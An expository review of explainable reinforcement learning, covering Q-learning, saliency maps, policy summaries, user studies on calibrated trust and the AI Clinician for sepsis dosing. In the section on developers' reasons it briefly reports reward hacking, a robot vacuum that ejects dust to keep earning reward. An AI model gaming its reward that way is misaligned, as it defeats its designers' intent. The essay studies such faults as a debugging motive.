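# Why explain the decisions of reinforcement learning agents: trust, fairness, legal accountability and debugging

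## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean to explain its decisions?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program is called an agent, and the world it acts in is called the environment. Researchers have trained agents to play Atari games and Go, fly drones and run heating systems, and they are developing others to plan medical treatment.

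Training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In most recent work, that rule is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of settings that come from training rather than from a programmer. Such a policy can play a game very well even though nobody, including its builders, can say why it took a particular action, such as turning left. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that tries to explain these decisions.

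### How an agent learns a policy

In Ms Pac-Man, an Atari game, the player steers a character through a maze, eating pills for points and avoiding ghosts. At each time step, an agent playing the game receives an observation, here the pixels on the screen, and picks an action, such as "move right". The game then advances by one step and returns a reward, a number that is positive for eating a pill and zero for moving through an empty stretch of corridor. The designers write the reward function, the formula used to calculate these numbers, and in the basic set-up the agent gets no other statement of its goal.

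A policy, usually written π, can be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. A good policy is one that earns a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time step t as

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

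where r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a pill worth 10 points on the next step adds 10 to the return. The same pill three steps away adds 8.1, and fifty steps away it adds about 0.06, so the choice of γ decides how far ahead it pays the agent to plan.

The other quantity that matters for explanation is the Q-value: the return the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a formula that refers back to itself:

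$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

The value of action a in situation s is the immediate reward R plus the discounted average value of the next situation and action. P gives the probability of each next situation s′, and π gives the probability of each action a′ the agent might take there.

The agent starts without these values and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it corrects its estimate after every step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

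$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

where α is the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1, the current estimate for "move right" is 5, the move earns 10 points, and the best action in the next situation has a value of 20. With γ at 0.9 the new evidence points to 10 + 18 = 28, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 28 and becomes 7.3. Training consists of a great many small corrections of this sort, and at no point does anyone write down a reason.

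In a tiny environment, an agent can store all its Q-values in a table and look them up. Ms Pac-Man has far too many possible screens for that, so a neural network has to approximate the table (or, in other algorithms, the policy itself). *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes networks of thousands of nodes whose decisions nobody can judge by simple inspection. The engineers who build them understand the mathematics, but they cannot tell how the network will arrive at a decision without further analysis. *Complementary reinforcement learning towards explainable agents* (Lee, 2019) notes that even extensive testing does not let people fully predict what such an agent will do.

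A policy for CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, can be a small decision tree. Each branching point tests one measurement and each end point gives an action, so a reader can trace any decision through the tree.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

Most explanation techniques were first developed for classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to a category such as "cat". Gajcin and Dusparic point out that a policy, like a classifier, takes in a set of features and produces a single output, which is why researchers could apply several of these techniques to RL almost unchanged. But policies are trained quite differently, and this affects what counts as a good explanation.

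A classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answer, but the Ms Pac-Man agent's only feedback is a score. Nobody tells it that "left" was the right move at step 212. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, see this as a practical difficulty, because without human-labelled data linking observations to actions, there is little to build reasons from that a person would recognise.

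The score also tends to arrive late. If the agent loses a life, the cause may be a turn it took forty steps earlier, before the ghosts closed in. Working out which past actions led to an outcome is called the credit assignment problem, and Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, list it among the reasons why so little explanation research had dealt with RL. They also mention the dependence between training examples. Standard methods assume that examples are independent, but an RL agent generates its own by acting, and each one depends on what it did before. A policy that learned early on to avoid one corner of the maze will have very little experience of that corner.

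The largest difference is that a single action often makes sense only as part of a sequence. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent must pick up a coloured key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. Suppose a user asks why the agent moved right. The reason could be a past event (it had already picked up the blue key), a future goal (the blue lock is in that direction), or a trade-off (the route across the ice is quicker, and the agent puts speed above safety). An explanation based only on the features of the current square could miss all three.

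Research on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) still largely neglects sequences of actions. Saulières sorted the XRL literature by what each method explains and found 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences. Saulières thinks this is probably due to the influence of work on classifiers, where the only things to explain are the model and its individual decisions.

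### Five kinds of explanation

Here, an explanation is an account of why a policy acts as it does, in a form that a given audience can use. Five kinds recur in experiments, and the examples below illustrate them with Ms Pac-Man. The saliency and counterfactual examples come from published work that Saulières reproduces, and the other three are made up.

- A *saliency map* is a picture marking the parts of an observation that most influenced an action. For a frame in which the agent moved right, one such map marks Ms Pac-Man and the pills along the right-hand path, and leaves the icon for a spare life blank.
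- *Reward decomposition* splits a Q-value into the separate kinds of reward the agent expects. "Move right" might come out as +40 for pills and −15 for ghosts, against +10 and −2 for "move left", which shows that the agent is accepting more danger for the sake of more pills.
- A *policy summary* is a short selection of situations or video clips meant to show how an agent generally behaves. A viewer might watch five clips of the moments when a ghost was closest and see that the agent always runs for the nearest corner.
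- A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise. Next to a frame in which the agent moves right, the user sees an altered frame, with Ms Pac-Man safe in the left part of the maze, in which it would have moved left.
- A *surrogate policy* is a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree, fitted to imitate the original policy. One branch might read: if a ghost is within four squares, move away from it; otherwise move towards the nearest pill.

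Saliency maps and reward decomposition each have a limitation that comes from how they work. To make a saliency map, researchers either blur one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the network's output changes, or compute directly how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Both procedures use only the current frame. In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward function into named parts, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part. These Q-values sum to the total Q-value. The designer has to split the reward before training starts, so the method can't explain an agent that has already been trained without the split.

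For policy summaries the best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out situations where a wrong move would be costly. It scores each situation by the gap between the best and the worst available Q-value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

and then shows the highest-scoring situations together with the steps around them. The Q-values are the agent's own estimates, as Gajcin and Dusparic stress, and may be inexact. If the agent badly misjudges a dangerous situation, a summary built on its estimates could well leave that situation out.

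A second neural network, which learns to redraw the screen, produces the counterfactual frames. These frames can be obviously wrong. One published method took a frame in which the agent moved right and produced a "move left" frame from which Ms Pac-Man had disappeared.

To build a surrogate policy, researchers run the original policy, record what it does in each situation, and fit a simple model to the record. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the result explains the approximation, not the original policy, and may fail in situations missing from the record. Making the surrogate bigger can improve its performance but also make it harder to follow. In one experiment on a Mario game that Gajcin and Dusparic describe, deeper trees earned more reward but had longer decision paths.

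Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the policy does. In the usual test, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, researchers remove the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance collapses. They then remove the ones marked as unimportant and check that little changes. An explanation with high fidelity can still be useless to the person reading it, so this test alone is not enough to evaluate an explanation.

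### Explanation and justification

A justification is an account of why an action was acceptable, which can easily differ from what caused it. Gajcin and Dusparic recount an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, who added a few pixels to Atari frames to encode an expert's most likely move. The agent learned to play well, but saliency maps revealed that its choices depended on these hint pixels. Anyone could have justified a particular move by pointing out that it was the expert's move. The explanation, that the agent relied on the hints, would alarm anyone who planned to use it without them.

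Conversely, "The agent crossed the ice because it puts speed above safety" may be a complete and accurate explanation, but it does not settle whether crossing the ice was all right.

The surveys do not always distinguish explanation from justification. Krajna and colleagues define justification as answering why a decision was made, in order to increase trust, which is closer to what most people would call an explanation. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write that transparency justifies a system's decisions and enables them to be fair and ethical. That seems too strong, because transparency may reveal that a policy has terrible grounds for its decisions, which would show that they are unjustified.

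*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) trains an agent directly to do its task through decisions that people can defend. Two debating agents take turns presenting evidence for two rival decisions, each up to a fixed number of pieces, and a human judge then states which decision the evidence favours. Training combines a reward based on this verdict with the ordinary reward from the environment. This may be what accountability requires. But the evidence comes from the debaters, not from an inspection of the policy, so a developer cannot tell from it what caused the action.

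An audience may mistake a plausible explanation for a valid one. Some systems learn to write explanations in plain English from examples in which people gave reasons for an agent's actions. Milani and colleagues caution that these explanations can be plausible without being valid, and that any trust they create is not based on how the agent decides.

### Four reasons and the people behind them

Why go to this trouble? The surveys give broadly the same answers, and each answer has a different person in mind.

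The user has to decide whether to rely on the agent. Puiutta and Veith put trust first, arguing that people will not use a system they do not trust. Wells and Bednarz add that people can also err by relying on unreliable automation, so more trust is not always better. The more careful aim, which appears in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the system's actual reliability. Users also differ, and Hickling and colleagues contrast the operator of an automated production line, who knows the equipment, with a member of the public riding in a self-driving car.

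The person affected by a decision may never use the system that made it. Explanation matters to them as a question of fairness, because a model can absorb historical bias from its training, and someone a decision goes against has an interest in knowing the grounds for it. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan by an AI system and wants to know what to change. It is a good example, but lenders' scoring models are typically classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents, and the equivalent person is harder to identify when an agent steers a car or sets a thermostat.

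A court or regulator wants either an account of a decision after it is made or proof of compliance beforehand. Several surveys cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the source of a right to an explanation. Hickling et al. and Wells and Bednarz also mention that explanations might help establish fault and settle insurance claims after accidents.

Developers need to find an agent's faults, preferably before deployment. Gajcin and Dusparic mention policies that rely on accidental correlations, and also reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. Krajna and colleagues add that explanations can help with discovery, because people might learn new strategies from an agent that plays better than they do. This is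 a good reason to study chess programs, but it doesn't affect anyone's safety or rights.

These reasons are sensible, but the surveys do little to establish them. Cheng and colleagues state in a single clause that interpretability is crucial for trust, compliance and debugging. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the lack of explainability as the main bottleneck to using deep RL in the real world, an empirical claim that would need evidence about why companies and hospitals don't use deep RL.

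Puiutta and Veith support the claim that transparency makes users accept a system by citing a paper from 2000 on explaining automated recommendations. For the claim that an effective system can hide faults, they quote a sentence by Lee and cite two experiments, both on image classifiers. Two years later, *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the points about trust, acceptance, the GDPR and usefulness in the same order and refers readers to Puiutta and Veith for more, which makes these reasons more familiar but adds no support for them.

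The first of these surveys, by Puiutta and Veith, already gave cause for doubt. It describes a study by Madumal and colleagues in which people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. Causal explanations made people better at predicting the agent's next move and more satisfied with what they were told, but did not significantly improve their trust.

Studies of this kind are scarce. Only five of the thirteen methods that Puiutta and Veith selected were evaluated for whether non-expert users found them satisfying or useful. Of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, 16 used video games as their test bed and two dealt with autonomous vehicles. Saulières's much larger review found user studies in 55 of 238 works. User studies also bear mainly on the user's reason for wanting explanations. The developer's reason requires a different measure, and researchers have begun to apply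 one. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) judges explanation methods by their value in repairing faulty agents.

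## Do explanations give ordinary users an accurate picture of an agent?

Arguments for explaining an agent to its users usually start from the claim that people who cannot follow its reasoning will find it hard to trust, and so will not use it. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* makes roughly this argument, and adds that people sometimes doubt an agent's actions because they cannot tell what it is doing or why.

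This argument is partly right, but it treats rising trust as the sign of a good explanation. Whether users should trust an agent more depends on how reliable the agent is.

### Why more trust is the wrong target

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on how people come to rely on automated systems. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand completely, because trust then guides how much people rely on the system.

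People can rely on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on it for a task it can't do well, and disuse is rejecting it for a task it can. The corresponding attitudes are overtrust, which exceeds what the system can do, and undertrust (Lee and See call it "distrust"), which falls short of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

Suppose an agent chooses correctly 90% of the time in routine situations and 50% of the time in unusual ones, and that both are equally common. A user working alone is right 75% of the time in either. If an explanation persuades the user to always follow the agent, the share of correct decisions drops from 75% to 70%. If the user follows the agent in routine situations but uses their own judgment in unusual ones, the share rises to 82.5%.

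A user who knows that an agent is right 70% of the time overall still doesn't know when to step in. The user lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

Later researchers have also asked whether trust is warranted, one of several related notions in a systematic review of appropriate trust by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024). Roughly, trust is warranted if people have it because the system is trustworthy. A passenger might trust a self-driving car because it has a handsome dashboard. If the car happens to drive well, the passenger's trust matches its capabilities but is unwarranted, and the passenger would still trust the car if a software update made it dangerous.

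These points suggest a better argument for explanation, which is that it gives users an accurate mental model of how the agent behaves. Users can then judge where the agent is likely to do well or badly, and rely on it accordingly. Either step could fail, and experiments with lay users have mostly tested whether they form an accurate model.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most (78%) had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, the kind of game used in the study.

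The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of the four quarters of a map at each decision point. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points if it or its allies were harmed. Every participant worked through the same 14 decision points. They looked at the map, predicted which object the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. The control group saw nothing more, while the other three groups were then shown saliency maps, reward bars (a bar chart that breaks the reward into six kinds), or both.

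At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave each description 25% for each of four basic concepts it covered, then added a little for subtle points and deducted a little for mistakes.

Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The researchers also compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

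Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, realised that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to expect them because it sometimes acted at random during training, in order to explore, and so sometimes hit its allies. These accidents lowered its Q-values, which stayed low after training ended and the random actions stopped. This would be very hard to learn just by watching the trained agent, because it never seemed to attack an ally when it had any other option.

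People's accuracy in predicting the agent's actions varied a great deal from one situation to the next, and no group got better over the 14 decision points. In one case, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. No group predicted this better than by guessing, and everyone who had only the reward bars got it wrong.

At three other decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, a control participant correctly predicted that the agent would target the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

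The people who described the agent best were not reliably better at predicting what it would do. This may be partly because of how the descriptions were graded. One common point was that the agent tries to maximise its score, which reward bars make almost explicit. But a user deciding whether to intervene needs to know how the agent will weigh its own health against an ally's in a particular case, and they can't work that out just from knowing that it tries to maximise its score.

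An earlier experiment, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, also found that results depended on the situation. Forty participants watched clips of an agent playing Ms Pac-Man and predicted its next move. Half had screenshots, and half had saliency maps that shaded whole objects, such as a ghost or a pellet, by how much they affected the agent's Q-value. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the saliency group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference.

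The averages hide opposite effects in individual clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Ms Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, as a human player might, while 60% of the saliency group correctly expected her to keep moving down towards the pellets. In another clip, the screenshot group did significantly better. If a saliency map helps in some situations and misleads in others, users need to know when to rely on it, but the participants did not have this information.

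### Working out what an agent is trying to do

Predicting a single move is a narrow test, since an RL agent is trained to maximise its return over many steps. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, instead asked people to identify the agent's goal. They trained four Ms Pac-Man agents with different reward functions. The first earned reward for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and the third for every moment it survived. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

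The researchers recruited 100 people online in North America and the UK. Each answered 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation. Each question showed a frame from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant picked one of the four goals. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
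|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Plain statement of its next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

("Confident" here combines the answers "confident" and "very confident".)

Explanations of the future did better than explanations of the next action because different goals often call for the same move. Ms Pac-Man might head left towards an energy pill for the pill's own value, to hunt ghosts afterwards, or to protect herself from them. The next move alone doesn't distinguish these goals, but a few more seconds of play often will. Even with the video, participants sometimes confused agents whose strategies overlapped. They identified the agent that hunted ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one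 that ate dots only 40.5% of the time, often mistaking it for the hunter.

The result for the reward forecast is weaker than it looks. Participants identified the self-destructive agent from its forecast 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three. Towers and colleagues point out that only this agent had negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs alone. The evidence that explanations of the future are effective therefore comes mostly from the video. But a video of an agent playing reveals little about its network, so a sceptic could reasonably say that people learned most about the agent by watching it.

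Participants did worst with saliency maps. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Participants tended to think that the dot-eating agent was hunting ghosts, that the ghost-hunting agent was trying to survive, that the agent trying to survive was hunting ghosts, and that the agent trying to die was eating dots. Random guessing would have spread the answers more evenly.

Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if the features the user considers important for a given goal are the ones the network relies on for that goal. A map that marks a ghost as important doesn't show whether the agent is trying to flee the ghost, eat it or get caught by it. The user has to infer the goal, and will naturally do so from their own idea of how to play the game. If users share that idea, they will make the same mistake, and asking more of them will not average it out.

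Participants were often sure of these wrong answers. With the plain statement of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, and about 28% of those were right. Of the very confident answers, only 20.8% were right. Accuracy generally rose with confidence for the video, but confidence was a nearly useless guide to accuracy for the other three. Participants overtrusted their own reading of the explanation.

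The experiment asked only four questions per explanation and had no attention checks along the way, and several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. Clearer instructions might well raise the scores, although every participant had already read a summary of each explanation type and been asked a question about it. But Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, also found poor performance alongside high confidence, using different tasks and explanations.

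### Feeling that you understand

Ranking the explanations by how well participants said they understood the agent (the last column of the table) would have put them in the wrong order. Participants rated their understanding almost as highly with the plain statement of the next action (3.50) as with the video (3.56), but they were right about half as often with the statement. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, though it had the second-best accuracy.

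Many studies mainly ask users for their opinions of the explanations. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) had ten computer science graduate students compare a visual interface for questioning an agent with written explanations. The students found the visual interface much easier to understand and said it increased their trust more. The study did not test whether they had understood the agent correctly.

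Two studies from 2026 show that the habit persists. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explained a strategy-game agent with cause-and-effect diagrams showing, for example, that more barracks lead to more soldiers. Participants' average ratings on three questions about trust ranged from 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5. But there were only eight participants, all veteran players of such games and therefore not typical of ordinary users. They rated trust only for the diagrams, with no comparison, so the ratings cannot show that trust rose or that a rise would have been justified.

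Zhang and colleagues also ran a small prediction test, and they call the whole study exploratory. Participants got all eight answers right with the diagrams and four out of eight without them. One question was which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, which is close to asking what the diagram displays.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) studied a larger sample of 50 people. They fitted a decision tree to imitate a Ms Pac-Man agent and asked participants to work out which action the tree would give in four situations. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers call this rating exercise a "trust calibration task", but measuring calibration would also require comparing people's trust with how often the tree is right.

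The comprehension test also has a problem, because someone could follow the tree perfectly and learn nothing about how the agent treats ghosts. Each branch checks the value of a numbered feature that a neural network extracted from the screen, for example whether feature 13 is above 0.81. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning.

Users' ratings of explanations can differ from their actual understanding, perhaps partly because feeling that they understand is enough to produce trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 128 people looked at visual explanations of AI systems (not RL agents), with or without accompanying text from a language model. The text raised both their sense of understanding and their trust, and the analysis suggests that trust rose partly because people felt they understood more. The argument from acceptance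 depends on this link between felt understanding and trust. But the study measured perceived rather than actual understanding, and people can feel they understand even when the explanation is wrong.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, again without an RL agent. They asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted stretches of a line graph. Because the researchers had designed the classifier, they knew which stretches affected its decisions and could control how much of the highlighting was correct. People predicted 69.0% of decisions correctly when the highlighting was fully correct, 54.4% when it was 70% correct, and 52.5% when it was 55% correct. Guessing would give 50%.

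Their sense of understanding fell much less. With fully correct highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 40% and 37% still agreed in the two worst conditions. Ratings had some relation to accuracy when the highlighting was fully correct, but mostly very little otherwise. This suggests that users may not notice when an explanation has low fidelity, since they normally have no way to check it.

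Explanations can also be uninformative without being wrong. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with vacuous ones. People who received the useful ones did significantly better on objective measures of their mental model, but the two groups were equally satisfied.

### What should researchers measure?

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that studies of explanations should measure what people can do with them. Ratings measure what users think of an explanation, and they can vary with how the questions are worded and who is in the sample. Yet researchers often call an explanation successful because users rated it highly, without testing it for its intended purpose or on its intended audience.

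Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring actionability instead, which they define as the ability of an explanation to affect or change human behaviour. That definition alone is too broad, because an explanation that persuades people to follow bad advice also changes their behaviour. But most of the tests they propose have right answers or scores, which solves this problem.

To test understanding of a single agent, they suggest asking people to predict its next action, next sub-goal or overall goal, or to say what would have to change for it to act differently. For people working alongside an agent, they suggest measuring the team's performance and how often its members get in each other's way.

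When users are asked to predict an agent's next action, they may be able to guess it, and the test can't be used with any explanation that reveals the action. Asking about the agent's goal requires several trained agents, as in the Ms Pac-Man experiment, which used this test. Asking about sub-goals is more useful for long tasks, but there is no agreed way to determine what an agent's sub-goal is.

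Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, and suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could sometimes serve as this baseline. By that standard, the saliency maps in the Ms Pac-Man experiment did no better than the baseline (22.5% against 28.7%). A control group matters because people bring their own knowledge to these tasks. In the strategy game, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly at four of the 14 decision points. Researchers who tested only those four points without a control group could have attributed correct predictions to their explanations rather than to what people already knew.

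Objective tests can also give conflicting results. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 people who saw fully correct highlighting predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions, but only 12 of them could name the rule the classifier used. Anderson and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Explanations improved people's descriptions but did not consistently improve their predictions. Understanding an agent is probably not a single ability, so it makes sense to choose a test based on what the user will have to do.

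Ratings are still worth collecting because they show which explanations people prefer, and an accurate explanation that people dislike may go unused. They are much more useful alongside an objective score. An accuracy of 28% is considerably worse if people are confident in their answers, since they will then act on them. Gyevnar and Towers warn that explanations can leave users with strong false beliefs about an agent, and so worse off than people who had no explanation.

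A good score for understanding an agent does not show that a user's trust in it is well calibrated. In the RL experiments above, lay participants described agents, predicted their moves and guessed their goals, but none had to decide whether to follow or overrule an agent, as doctors have had to in experiments on treatment advice.

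## Do explanations help doctors accept good advice and refuse bad advice?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care try to keep the patient's blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. But excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. The doctor has to reconsider both doses every few hours, and each choice affects the patient's condition at the next one.

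RL suits dosing decisions in sepsis, and researchers have built several systems that recommend doses. They have also shown such recommendations to intensive care doctors and recorded what the doctors did. Sepsis is therefore a good place to test whether explanations help experts follow an agent's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known of these systems, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). An agent can't try out doses on real patients, so they trained theirs on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables, including the patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and recent treatment.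 A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, which are the agent's states.

Each action combines two doses. The researchers divided each treatment into five levels (none, and four ranges of increasing size), which gives 25 combinations. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and there are no other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward for survival that comes 18 steps (three days) later still adds about 84 to the return. The agent is therefore not rewarded for improving the next blood pressure reading at the expense of the patient's survival.

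From the records, the researchers estimated how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, leaving out transitions that they had seen fewer than five times. They could then calculate Q-values and pick the action with the highest one in each state:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The result is a table that lists one recommended action for each of the 750 states. It contains no neural network, and anyone can look up a recommendation. But if a doctor reads that a patient is in state 517 and should get a little fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor, the table doesn't show what patients in that state have in common or why this combination scored higher than the other 24. So even a policy that people can read line by line may need explaining.

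### No agreed right answer

Researchers can check a program's cancer diagnoses from scans against biopsies, but they have no such check for doses in sepsis. Each patient gets only one course of treatment, so nobody sees how a different one would have turned out, and some patients die even with good care. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, list questions that decades of research have left open, such as which patients need vasopressors and when to start them. They also note that randomised trials of different blood pressure targets found no difference in mortality.

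The researchers therefore had to estimate from old records how well patients would have done under the AI Clinician's policy. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight that depends on how closely the real treatment matched the recommendations:

$$\rho = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

For this calculation they gave the recommended action a probability of 99% and split the remaining 1% among the others. Suppose that in some state doctors choose the recommended doses 30% of the time and another combination also 30% of the time. Each step at which the doctor chose the recommended doses multiplies the patient's weight by 3.3. Each step at which the doctor chose the other combination multiplies it by about 0.0014, so a patient hardly counts after a single disagreement.

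Using 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, this method gave the AI policy a value of 84.5 and the doctors' actual treatment 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that the comparison is biased. If a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors, but it barely counts against an AI policy that would have done something different. They also noted the odd result in the original paper that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone usually scored higher than the doctors.

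Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy scores well because the only patients who match it are those healthy enough to need no drugs. The AI policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so they think its score can't have the same explanation. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the agent had only learned to do nothing. But they accept that where the AI and the doctors differ, the records provide little evidence either way, and those are the cases where a doctor most needs guidance. They describe the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that no hospital had adopted any system of this kind for sepsis treatment by April 2026.

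Explanations therefore seem necessary. Advice that agrees with normal practice is easy to check but adds little. The AI Clinician is interesting because it departs from normal practice. Patients at the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under its policy. When a doctor disagrees with a recommendation, they have to work out whether it is a mistake or reflects a pattern that doctors have missed. There is no known correct answer to compare it with and no record of results at the bedside, so the reasons behind the recommendation seem to be the only thing left to examine.

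In the original paper, Komorowski and colleagues offered a limited explanation of the policy. They fitted a second model to predict when the policy would give each drug, ranked the patient variables by how much they helped the prediction, and concluded that the policy relied on sensible ones. Jeter and colleagues objected that a ranking over all patients doesn't explain the dose for any one of them. Komorowski and colleagues agreed, and said they had only meant to show which variables mattered overall. A doctor treating a particular patient would therefore need a different kind of explanation.

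### Explanations and what doctors prescribe

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and tested it with 24 intensive care clinicians, most of them senior physicians. Each clinician thought aloud while choosing treatments for four patients from the records. For the first patient they had no AI advice, and for the second they had a recommendation in words. For the third they also saw a chart of the five features that most influenced which state the model assigned the patient to. For the fourth they saw five possible treatments, ranked by the agent's estimate of their value and coloured by how often doctors had used them. The researchers chose patients for whom the AI's advice differed from what doctors usually did.

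The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it explained its recommendation with a feature chart than when it gave the recommendation alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But the explanations barely changed their decisions. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

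These percentages count only full agreement, so they leave out much of what the clinicians did. Twelve of the 24 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, which meant accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or delaying part of the plan. One had no great objection to a small dose of noradrenaline but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three either accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, and two took at least some of the advice every time. Some recommendations seemed strange to the clinicians, one of whom said that giving 75 ml of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her".

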